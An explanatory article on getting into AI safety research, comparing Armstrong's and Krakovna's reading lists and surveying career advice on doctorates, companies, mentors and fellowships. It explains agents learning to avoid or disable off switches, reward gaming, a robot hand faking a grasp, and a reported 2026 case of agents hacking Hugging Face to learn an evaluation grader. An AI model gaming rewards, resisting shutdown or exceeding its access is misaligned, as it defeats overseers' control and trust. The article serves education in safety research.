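# Victoria Krakovna's advice on getting into AI safety research

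## Who wrote "How to get into AI safety research", and what does it say?

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She works in AI safety research, which is technical work on preventing AI systems, especially ones more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. Since 2016 she has published a reading list, a short course and some career advice for people who want to enter the field. She came to the subject during a doctorate spanning statistics and machine learning, she says in *Victoria Krakovna*, a question-and-answer profile from the Future of Life Institute.

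Machine learning (ML) means building programs that learn their behaviour from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, one branch of ML, a system learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In *AI safety technical research*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that only around 300 people in 2022 were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

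Some safety researchers work mainly by argument and mathematics (conceptual research), and others mainly by experiments on trained models (empirical research). AI companies also distinguish research scientists, whom they expect to set research directions, from research engineers, who mainly build and run experiments, though the roles overlap. Krakovna does both conceptual and empirical research. Her posts on the community site LessWrong include theoretical work on why trained agents might seek power and tests of whether AI models would sabotage their own safeguards.

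### The author

"How to get into AI safety research" appeared under Stuart Armstrong's byline on 18 May 2022, on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical discussion of alignment. Krakovna did not write it. The writer apologises for recommending "one of my own papers", *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Krakovna is not an author of that paper. A commenter also calls the recommendations "Stuart's list".

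Krakovna's LessWrong page has seven posts from 2022, none with this title. The closest in date to Armstrong's post is *Paradigms of AI alignment*, an overview of the field that came out two weeks later. She may have written something with a similar title on her personal blog, since a piece posted only there would not be among the seven. Her known reading advice is in a separate document, *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2016).

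Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who used to work at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Stuart Armstrong*, his profile on the OECD's AI policy site. In 2016 he was also a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for a mathematical approach to alignment, according to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). By March 2022 he had moved to a start-up, which he introduced in *We're Aligned AI AMA* as an Oxford company doing applied alignment research.

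### The five recommendations

The post takes about a minute to read. Someone with a mathematics background had asked Armstrong how to get into the field, and he based his answer on his own path, which also began in mathematics. He warned that other people's experiences may differ.

Armstrong begins with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines much more intelligent than people could be very hard to control. Armstrong picked it because it condenses the main arguments about the power and risk of AI and offers a framework for thinking about both. In *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an article that draws on interviews with safety researchers, three interviewees named the book as an important influence on their decision to enter the field. The article cautions that *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on AI risk when they were becoming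 interested, and that it may not be the best one for newcomers now. It suggests two more recent books, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*.

The second item is the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Armstrong recommends it because a mathematician can learn from it the basics of what ML researchers do and most of the vocabulary of ML and AI papers. The claim about vocabulary is generous, since the book covers one branch of ML, but it holds for the older alignment papers on his list, which take their definitions from reinforcement learning.

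*Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, by the logician Peter Smith, explains the incompleteness theorems. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. Armstrong says the book finally made this clear to him, and he considers the theorems important for understanding how MIRI and many LessWrong writers approached AI and decision theory. MIRI studied idealised agents that reason by formal proof, including about copies or successors of themselves, and Gödel's second theorem, the one about consistency, limits how far such an agent can trust its own proofs. A newcomer who plans to run experiments on language models does not need to read this book.

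*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda, is on the list because it gives an overview of alignment methods and of MIRI's view of the subject. Its topics include how to stop an AI system from having large unintended effects on its surroundings, a problem Krakovna has also worked on. Armstrong recommends MIRI's other publications and the writings of its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky for a deeper understanding.

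He chose the remaining paper, his own, as an example of moving back and forth between ML concepts and alignment concepts until reaching a result. The result was a way to shut down some ordinary learning systems without them learning to resist.

### A robot that is sometimes switched off

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky says that if people interrupt an agent (any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them), it must not learn to avoid future interruptions. He treats this as part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

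Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* uses a warehouse robot to introduce the problem. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which matters more and earns 1. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it earns 0. If we assume for simplicity that the robot does one job a day, going out earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay in. The rewards were set correctly, but the human's interventions changed the task the robot was learning from.

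A robot that sorts too many boxes does no great harm, but the same arithmetic can favour disabling an off switch. Krakovna and Orseau co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which turns this problem into a small test on a board of squares. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The short route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption freezes the agent until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. If the short route takes 10 steps and the detour by the button takes 16, the short route earns either 40 or −100, an average of −30, while the detour always earns 34, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button.

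Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. The first is to stop treating the interruption as something that happens in the world. Instead, the operator temporarily takes over the agent's choice of actions, so that from the learner's side it looks as though the agent had decided to turn back. In their notation, a policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action *a* after a history *h*, and the interruptible version of that policy is

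INT(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates when an interruption should happen. π_INT is the behaviour the operator imposes, such as stopping or stepping back from the cliff, and θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. The agent's policy π is safely interruptible if, for any I and π_INT, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 and π still eventually performs as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

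The second part is the choice of learning algorithm. An on-policy learner estimates how good its actions are given the way it actually behaves, lapses and interruptions included. An off-policy learner can estimate how good they would be under the best behaviour, even while it is behaving in some other way. The standard examples are Sarsa (on-policy) and Q-learning (off-policy). Both keep a table of estimates, one for each action in each state, and both nudge an old estimate towards new experience by a fraction α, the learning rate. Leaving out the discount that both apply to later rewards, the rules are:

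- Sarsa: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + estimate for the action actually taken next)
- Q-learning: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + estimate for the best action available next)

Take the robot again, with α = 0.1. Stepping outside earns nothing in itself. Once outside, the robot can carry a box (worth 1) or turn back empty-handed (worth 0). Suppose it has already learned these values, so its estimate for going outside is 1. Then it rains, and the operator makes it turn back. Sarsa updates the estimate using the action that followed, turning back, which lowers it to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. After five rainy days in a row, the estimate is 0.59, below the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot stays in. Over a long mixture of wet and dry days, the estimate hovers around 0.5. Q-learning uses the best available action, carrying a box, so its estimate stays at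 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 and the robot goes out again the next morning.

Both parts are necessary. If the operator let the robot choose "carry a box" and then picked the robot up, the zero would go into the table under carrying boxes, and Q-learning would drift towards 0.5 as well. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple modification is enough for Sarsa. In effect, the update has to use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

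Even a well-trained agent may avoid interruptions, as a two-state example in the paper shows. In the first state, the agent can take a reward of 0.9 and stay, or take 1 and move to a second state. There it can keep earning 1, but an interruption forces an action worth 0. Each step into the future halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, always taking 1 is worth 2 in total and always taking 0.9 is worth 1.8. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first plan is worth less than 1.75, so the best reward-maximiser never enters the second state. More training will not remove this avoidance, because avoiding the second state maximises the agent's reward.

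The guarantee for Q-learning requires an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. An operator who always interrupted in the same situation would prevent that, so θ has to start below 1, which means the button sometimes fails early in training. The bias also disappears only in the limit, not by any particular time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once, where off-policy methods are again the natural candidates.

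Orseau and Armstrong also prove that designers could make even an ideal agent, one too powerful for any computer to run, safely interruptible in deterministic environments. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The proof shows that resistance is not inevitable, but it gives no assurance about the systems companies train, which may not satisfy its assumptions.

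Leike and colleagues trained one off-policy agent (Rainbow) and one on-policy agent (A2C) in gridworlds, and neither did well on the group of tests that includes the off switch. Their off switch freezes the agent in place and does not override its actions, so Q-learning's immunity does not carry over. They also built a case in which off-policy learning is the worse choice. An agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5, after which it moves at random most of the time. An off-policy learner judges the whisky as if it would then follow the best policy, which walks straight to the gold. It therefore ignores the random moves, for the same reason that it ignores the operator. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns to avoid the whisky.

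### The replies, and what the post leaves out

Armstrong asked readers to add other sources. The post shows seven comments on LessWrong and two on the Alignment Forum. A commenter with the username JanB recommended AGI Safety Fundamentals, a training programme that teaches newcomers safety research over weeks or months. JanB also thought that Armstrong's list might suit some types of conceptual research, but that other types require reading more about machine learning.

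That criticism seems right. The only ML textbook among the five is about reinforcement learning, and nothing on the list covers how to train a neural network or run an experiment on one. The list was a reasonable start for a mathematician drawn to MIRI's problems in 2022, but it leaves out most of the daily work involved in the kind of testing Krakovna's team now does on language models.

The post is also only a reading list. Armstrong does not discuss whether to do a doctorate or join a company, how to find a mentor, which training programmes to apply to, or whether to try independent research outside universities and companies, which is usually funded by grants.

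## What does Krakovna recommend that newcomers read?

Krakovna's reading list, *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, is much longer than Armstrong's, with 36 readings and links to five larger collections, including MIRI's publications. The Future of Life Institute dates its copy 29 February 2016, but several of the papers came out in 2017, so Krakovna evidently kept adding to the list. A bibliography entry for the version on Krakovna's blog gives the date 19 October 2017 and lists a newer page, "AI Safety Resources", as the latest version.

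Krakovna's list opens with readings on why AI safety matters. For a popular audience, she recommends a *New York Times* article and Tim Urban's illustrated essay on the site *Wait But Why*. For technical readers, she recommends three pieces by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and her own essay, *AI risk without an intelligence explosion*. Krakovna thought that people overemphasised the intelligence explosion, a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly. Her essay argues that people who doubt it will happen still have reason to think about safety.

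Eight technical overviews follow, including *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues on accidents with machine learning systems. The other 18 readings are technical works, mostly grouped by the problem they address.

Krakovna chose the readings for "relevance and/or brevity" and did not try to be comprehensive. She left out four areas because they were less neglected: safe exploration (learning by trial and error without doing damage), distributional shift (situations unlike the training data), adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model). She referred readers to *Concrete Problems* and a bibliography from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley for those areas. Leaving out less neglected areas is a reasonable way to keep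 a list short, but newcomers cannot judge how much an area matters from how neglected it is.

The newer page seems to follow the same plan. In *Lots of Links*, a directory last updated in December 2024, Linsefors describes it as a list of motivational resources and key papers for some subfields. But in June 2022 Krakovna referred readers to it for more detail on several research areas, including interpretability, so its coverage has probably widened. Its title has also changed, and *Self-study*, a 2026 catalogue of courses and reading lists, gives it as "AI Alignment Resources".

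### Four problems, with a paper on each

**Value learning** is the problem of getting a system to work out what people want when nobody can write it all down. In the standard approach, inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches an expert and infers the reward the expert is pursuing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the human should teach instead of just performing the task well.

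In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot does not know θ, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who chooses whatever is worth most at the time makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot can infer from this only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the two are about equally valuable, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. Teaching the robot this way gives a higher total whenever θ is between 41/92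 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

**Reward gaming** happens when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. One item on the list describes a boat-racing game in which the agent scores more by going in circles and hitting the same targets than by racing. Wireheading is an extreme form in which the agent interferes with the reward signal itself.

Krakovna co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), whose lead author is Tom Everitt. The paper distinguishes the true reward of each state from the reward the agent observes, which may be wrong because of, for example, a broken sensor. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done. If every pattern of corruption is possible, no strategy can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst strategy, because the agent can't tell a state worth 1 from a worthless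 state with a sensor stuck at 1.

Krakovna's one-line summary, that reinforcement learning agents "cannot overcome reward corruption", omits two ways they can do better. An agent can use another source of information about a state, such as a human's judgement of it, or, if corruption is rare, it can avoid maximising observed reward. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 states show a reward above 0.9, and that two of those 50 have broken sensors that read 1, higher than any of the others. An agent that maximises observed reward will choose a broken state, while an agent that picks at random among the 50 will choose one 4% of the time.

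**Interruptibility** is the problem of building agents that people can switch off. The list includes Orseau and Armstrong's paper on what an agent learns from being interrupted. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is about whether an agent has a reason to let people interrupt it.

A robot has a plan but is unsure whether the human would like the result. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human blocks the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide, so it has no reason to disable its off switch.

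This depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being fairly reliable. If the human makes the wrong call with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p, so the robot should wait only if p is below 0.4. A robot that is certain its plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the human might make a mistake. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* by Smitha Milli and colleagues, also on the list, is about how blind obedience can get in the way of learning what people prefer.

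**Scalable oversight** means supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot check everything the system does, or cannot easily judge it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A neural network then learned to estimate rewards that would explain those choices. If R_A and R_B are the total estimated rewards in clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

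P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the estimated rewards total 3 for A and 2 for B, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the estimates to fit the choices people made, while the agent learns to obtain the estimated reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip.

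The method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. Krakovna's 2022 overview of the field includes an example of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

### Compared with Armstrong's list

Three of the five recommendations in Armstrong's *How to get into AI safety research* are also on Krakovna's list: *Superintelligence*, *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The other two, a reinforcement learning textbook and a book on Gödel's theorems, have no equivalent on her list. The technical papers she lists require some knowledge of machine learning, and a reader who does not know what a policy or a reward function is will get stuck on most of them. Armstrong's list is also short enough to finish, and he gives a reason for every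 item.

Krakovna covers far more of the field than Armstrong, who recommends no paper devoted to learning from human feedback and no example of a trained system gaming its reward. Although he wrote in 2022, the newest alignment papers he recommends are from 2016, so Krakovna's 2017 list is more up to date in this respect. A mathematician could sensibly start with Armstrong's textbook and then read her papers.

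### An overview and a short course

Krakovna's *Paradigms of AI alignment: components and enablers*, published on 2 June 2022, grew out of a talk for student groups at University College London and Oxford. She also gave the talk as a computer science colloquium, and Tufts University's *Paradigms of AI alignment* is the abstract.

The post distinguishes three versions of a system's objective. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind, the design specification is what the designer implements (a reward function, for example), and the revealed specification is the objective that the system's behaviour suggests. Outer alignment means that the ideal and design specifications match, and inner alignment means that the design and revealed specifications match.

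The racing boat is a failure of outer alignment, since the designers wanted it to race but rewarded it for hitting targets. Krakovna illustrates a failure of inner alignment with a game called CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward during training, and the agent learned the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Putting the coin in varied places during training helps, but Krakovna points out that it is hard to vary everything that might matter.

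She calls outer and inner alignment the components of alignment, and calls research that makes them easier to get right the enablers. The enablers are interpretability, the study of bad incentives, and foundational questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal. She now considers scalable oversight, which was a group of two papers in the old list, the most promising class of approaches to outer alignment. She puts reward gaming and avoiding shutdown under bad incentives. The old list had no separate group for inner alignment, and interpretability was one of the areas she left out.

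The post also directly suggests that people who want to enter the field start with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to tell people honestly what it knows. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, proposed studying it with a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions about what the rest knows. The difficulty is that a reporter could learn to give whatever answers a human would find convincing, which would earn the same approval in training as honest ones.

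Krakovna suggests playing the "builder-breaker game" on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which one person proposes a solution and another looks for a case where it fails. The game is a good exercise for a beginner because it needs no computing power and gives quick feedback, but it is less clear that it leads to a solution. Krakovna's LessWrong page includes her own entry to an ELK contest from March 2022. She was "somewhat pessimistic" about solving ELK without first making progress on what honesty and agency are.

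Krakovna's newest teaching material is a Google DeepMind video course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. She (under the username Vika) and her DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah announced it on 14 February 2025 in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025). The course is for students, researchers and professionals, and has 75 minutes of short talks and exercises, with slides and a workbook.

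After a four-minute introduction, the first main part covers the arguments for extreme risk. One argument is that a system with almost any goal has reason to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation. A reader who tried the first exercise imagined an AI chess teacher whose real goal is to play as many moves as possible. It would drag out games and help its pupil improve just fast enough to keep them from quitting. This part also explains the difference between specification gaming (another name for reward gaming) and goal misgeneralisation.

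The other two parts cover DeepMind's technical and governance approaches. The technical part's guiding principle is informed oversight, the idea that whoever supervises an AI system should have the same information as the system. The governance part includes tests for dangerous capabilities. The course is probably the best place to start for someone with only an hour, but it presents one company's approach, and the announcement also advertised jobs for research scientists and engineers.

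### What has dated

Safety research now centres on large language models, and the old list has almost nothing on them. The transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, appeared in June 2017, only four months before the date of the blog version. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* warns that *Superintelligence*, which both Krakovna and Armstrong recommend, focuses little on modern deep learning.

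The areas that Krakovna left out as less neglected are now a large part of what a newcomer has to learn. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources from June 2025, includes none of her 36 readings. It includes a list of more than 45 project ideas in interpretability, a paper on that area's open problems, a guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, and over 100 projects on evaluations, which are tests of what models can do or tend to do. *Self-study* lists a Harvard graduate course that covers interpretability, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

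The problems have stayed relevant longer than the papers about them. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of a student group at MIT, begins with neural networks and transformers, but its session on outer alignment covers specification gaming and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies later used RLHF, the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues, to train chatbots. Their paper is the one on the old list most worth reading for a newcomer today.

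Reward gaming has also become a practical problem. In a recent post, Krakovna discussed a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to learn how the grader in their evaluation worked. A thousand agents used an improvised message board to coordinate the attack. The boat going in circles is a simple version of the same problem.

The works on idealised agents have aged the most of any on the list. One of them, *Logical Induction* (2016), is about how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. These works still matter to people who work on foundations, but someone who wants to test language models can skip them.

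### Who links to her lists

Other guides for newcomers have linked to Krakovna's page for years. mtrazzi (2018), in the small GitHub collection *AI-safety-resources*, called it a "great syllabus". In a discussion of del Castillo, Leong and Woods' *List of AI safety courses and resources* (2021), a commenter thought that parts of the page might be quite useful to people in AI governance, though it was more relevant to technical researchers. zef's *List of links for getting into AI safety* (2023), Linsefors and *Self-study* also include the page, and *Self-study* lists the DeepMind course too. 80,000 Hours included neither the page nor the course among its 67 resources. The links show that people thought the page worth passing on, but not how many newcomers read it or whether it helped them.

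## What does Krakovna say about doctorates, AI companies and mentors, and do others agree?

Krakovna has published much less advice about careers than about what to read. Most of her career advice is in two short paragraphs of her undated Future of Life Institute profile. She was answering a question about women who want to enter the field, but most of her answer applies to anyone.

### Her path and her advice

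As an undergraduate, Krakovna studied mathematics, statistics and computer science. During her doctorate she joined the rationality community, a loose movement of people interested in reasoning well, and became convinced that AI safety was important. This led her to cofound the Future of Life Institute. Organising its events introduced her to AI researchers and shifted her thesis towards machine learning. According to her Future of Life Institute board biography, she wrote the thesis at Harvard on building interpretable models. She joined DeepMind's safety team after finishing.

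She advises people starting a doctorate to choose a supervisor who is an effective and supportive mentor as well as a good researcher, and to ask a prospective supervisor's current students what that person is like to work with. She recommends internships during graduate school as a way to see different problems and research environments.

She also advises people to protect their time for deep work. Event organisers who want to improve diversity often ask female researchers to take on extra activities, and Krakovna tells women not to feel bad about refusing many of them. Her own event organising was also outside her research and helped her career a great deal, so the advice is to be selective.

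Krakovna's advice on doctorates is for people who have already decided to start one. She doesn't recommend doing one or compare it with a job or a fellowship. She does not seem to have published any advice on independent research.

### Is a doctorate necessary?

Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, discusses the choice in much more detail. In a section that he mostly copied from a careers FAQ by Krakovna's colleague Rohin Shah, he reports that DeepMind required a doctorate for research scientists but not for research engineers. Most people leading projects elsewhere had one too, probably because a doctorate teaches research skills that are hard to learn otherwise. But according to the same section, ten people without doctorates were leading research in April 2022 and were clearly worth funding.

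Rogers-Smith thinks people disagree about doctorates mainly because they disagree about how well a doctorate trains the skills that alignment research needs, but also because they disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. If AGI is five years away, a new doctoral student will probably graduate too late to do anything useful, but if it is 15 years away, the delay matters less. Someone who started a five-year doctorate when Rogers-Smith wrote this would finish in 2027.

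This argument is weaker for students who can work on safety during the doctorate, because they can be useful before they graduate. Rogers-Smith himself says that a doctorate looks much better if the research helps with alignment, and worse if it ties the student to a topic they may want to leave. GabeM sets similar conditions in *ML Safety Research Advice*: a good career reason, a compatible supervisor and a solid idea of what to research. GabeM expects people without these to waste a lot of time compared with taking a job instead.

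A doctorate is also not much of an entry route for a complete beginner. Rogers-Smith estimates that a decent chance at a top-20 machine learning programme takes roughly one workshop paper as first author and one major conference paper as about third author, so applicants need research experience before they apply. He suggests that undecided people start with research, which helps with applications for both doctorates and engineering jobs. Engineering practice helps much less with doctoral applications, which depend mostly on publications and references.

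80,000 Hours agrees that the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate, and adds that many technical safety roles, though definitely not all, require one. Its agreement is not independent, because Rogers-Smith helped with the article and Shah reviewed it. Prominent exceptions include Neel Nanda, who was leading a safety team at Google DeepMind at 26 without a doctorate, according to the podcast notes *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26 (Part 2)*.

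Krakovna's current requirements for newcomers don't include a degree. She is a mentor at MATS, a fellowship that pairs people with experienced safety researchers for about three months. In MATS's *Victoria Krakovna (GDM stream)*, she asks for four things:

- software engineering, including the ability to build on other people's code
- familiarity with topics such as deceptive alignment (a system pretending to share its developers' goals) and AI control (limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned)
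- the ability to think of interesting experiments and prioritise well
- clear communication, especially in writing, and a willingness to admit mistakes

The fellowship list is more useful to a newcomer than the old profile because it describes what Krakovna looks for in people she will supervise. DeepMind may ask for more when it hires for a job.

Peter Barnett's *How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022) draws on interviews with eleven people about the paths they had taken. Three had left doctorates, and almost all of the other eight had finished one or were still doing one. One exception was John Wentworth, an independent researcher who never went to graduate school. William Saunders, one of the three who left, stopped before writing his thesis and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. Alex Turner stayed in his doctorate but changed both his topic and his supervisor to work on safety.

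Barnett warns that his sample was not random and that survivorship bias may affect it. He talked to people who had got into the field, not to people who took the same paths and failed. The interviews show that several routes have worked, but not how often each one works.

### Working at an AI company

Krakovna likes doing research at DeepMind without having to teach or apply for grants. She also says watching AI progress as it happens informs her safety work. She gives these as reasons for enjoying her own job and doesn't argue that other people should prefer companies to universities.

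She finds it hard not knowing whether she is working on the right problems. When she wrote the profile, she was trying to make general AI safe before it existed, and she thought her work "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless". She sometimes envied AI researchers with more tangible problems. Her recent tests of whether language models sabotage their safeguards are more tangible, but it is still hard to know how much the results will matter for later systems, and moving to a university would not remove this uncertainty.

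Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he thinks working out what safety research to do is easier than putting it into practice at a company with competing constraints. He wants more practical research that companies will use. Someone who joins a company partly to influence its models should expect to spend some effort getting colleagues to adopt their results.

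Rogers-Smith suggests that people spend their first couple of years wherever they will learn the most, then move to wherever they can do the best alignment research. But he worries that they won't move, because it is easy for people to convince themselves that their current work is helping. He says this can happen even at companies that claim to focus on safety, though in 2022 he considered Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research safe bets.

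The choice also depends on the research topic. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) says that interpretability is much easier to research outside AI companies than scalable oversight is. A student who hasn't settled on a topic could follow Krakovna's advice and try a company through an internship.

### Finding a mentor

Others give much the same advice on mentors as Krakovna. Rogers-Smith tells students to find someone who supervises well and has time for them, and warns that this is usually not the most famous professor. He also suggests working on a topic that interests the supervisor, since students who pursue their own ideas early on usually get less feedback. Barnett's interviewees thought mentors were important for developing research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing.

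Ngo says that alignment is "mentorship-constrained", meaning that the field has too few experienced researchers to teach everyone who wants to learn. He thinks newcomers with little research experience should above all look for the best possible mentor. Because most of the best researchers don't work on alignment, that mentor may be in another area. But since doctorates are long and AGI may come soon, he adds that students should check that their supervisor would be excited about alignment-relevant work, a condition Krakovna doesn't mention.

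Ngo's description still seems right, although the number of mentors has grown a lot since then. MATS had 7 mentors for 31 fellows in its first full-scale programme, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. But demand has grown too. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120, or roughly 5%, received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. In an older comment, Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-director, put the acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many of the people it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers.

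A fellowship also gives fellows less of a mentor's time than newcomers might imagine. MATS expects mentors to spend at least one hour a week with each fellow, and on her MATS page, Krakovna offers one to two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. Over ten to twelve weeks, that comes to 10 to 24 hours. Fellows also get help from MATS's research managers and from each other, but a doctoral supervisor has years to teach a student how to choose problems.

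### Working independently

John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, argues for working without a boss or a supervisor. He was 29, set his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. His grant applications took about a day each to write, and he usually had a decision within a month.

Wentworth mainly argues that alignment is "preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers have not agreed on how to describe the problems, let alone solve them. The field therefore needs people with new approaches, and someone outside an organisation is freer to develop one. He advises newcomers to ask what the most important problems in alignment are and how they plan to solve them, and to draw on knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. He has used systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

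According to Wentworth's summary of a fund manager's view, getting a grant usually takes an application that shows a clear understanding of the problem, a reference from someone the fund trusts, or public writing that shows the same understanding. He expects most newcomers to need the public writing. He quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019, though he guesses that someone with his considerable background who knew what they wanted could do it in a few months. He was writing mainly for people with roughly graduate-level technical skills, whether or not they had a doctorate.

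Rogers-Smith is less keen on working independently early in a career. For conceptual research, he guesses that working closely with a strong alignment researcher is usually better than a doctorate, and that a good doctorate is better than working independently. Ngo accepts that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, but advises anyone who tries this to choose research with fast feedback. He also tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or proofs, which they will have to write themselves.

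Wentworth and Ngo disagree about what the field lacks. A supervisor with an established agenda may hold a newcomer back if the field lacks new ways of thinking about the problem. But if it mostly needs good experiments on neural networks, a newcomer without a mentor will spend months on mistakes that an experienced researcher would notice in a meeting. Ngo thinks newcomers overrate some lines of research, including Wentworth's main project, on "natural abstractions".

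Ngo's advice is safer for most newcomers. A researcher learns something even from a failed experiment, whereas someone working alone on a conceptual question can go a long time without learning that the idea is bad. Krakovna's mentoring is also closer to Ngo's approach, because in her later MATS stream the mentors propose the projects and the fellows work on them in teams.

Some people also do independent research after a fellowship. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni with 72 replies (a 46% response rate), Richards found that 29% were doing alignment research independently and 49% were working or interning in alignment or control. Grants are still available for people who want to try independent research. BlueDot Impact, which runs free AI safety courses, offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000.

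### Fellowships and what they lead to

In 2025 Krakovna supervised a team of Jennifer Za, Julija Bainiaskina, Nikita Ostrovsky and Tanush Chopra at London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs. She lists their write-up on controlling misaligned AI among her LessWrong posts. That year's programme ran full-time in London for 13 weeks, and teams of three or four each wrote a technical paper under a supervisor.

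The format for early 2027 is much the same. Participants spend a preliminary week comparing possible projects, then twelve weeks writing and submitting a paper. LASR Labs pays them £15,000 for living expenses. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers who had spent a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety.

The argument for a fellowship over a degree is that it takes months instead of years, and participants spend all of that time doing safety research with someone already in the field. People who expect AGI soon will find this especially persuasive. But three months is a short time to learn to choose good problems, and some alumni of LASR Labs and similar programmes go on to doctorates. A doctoral student can also do a fellowship over a summer, much like the internships Krakovna recommends.

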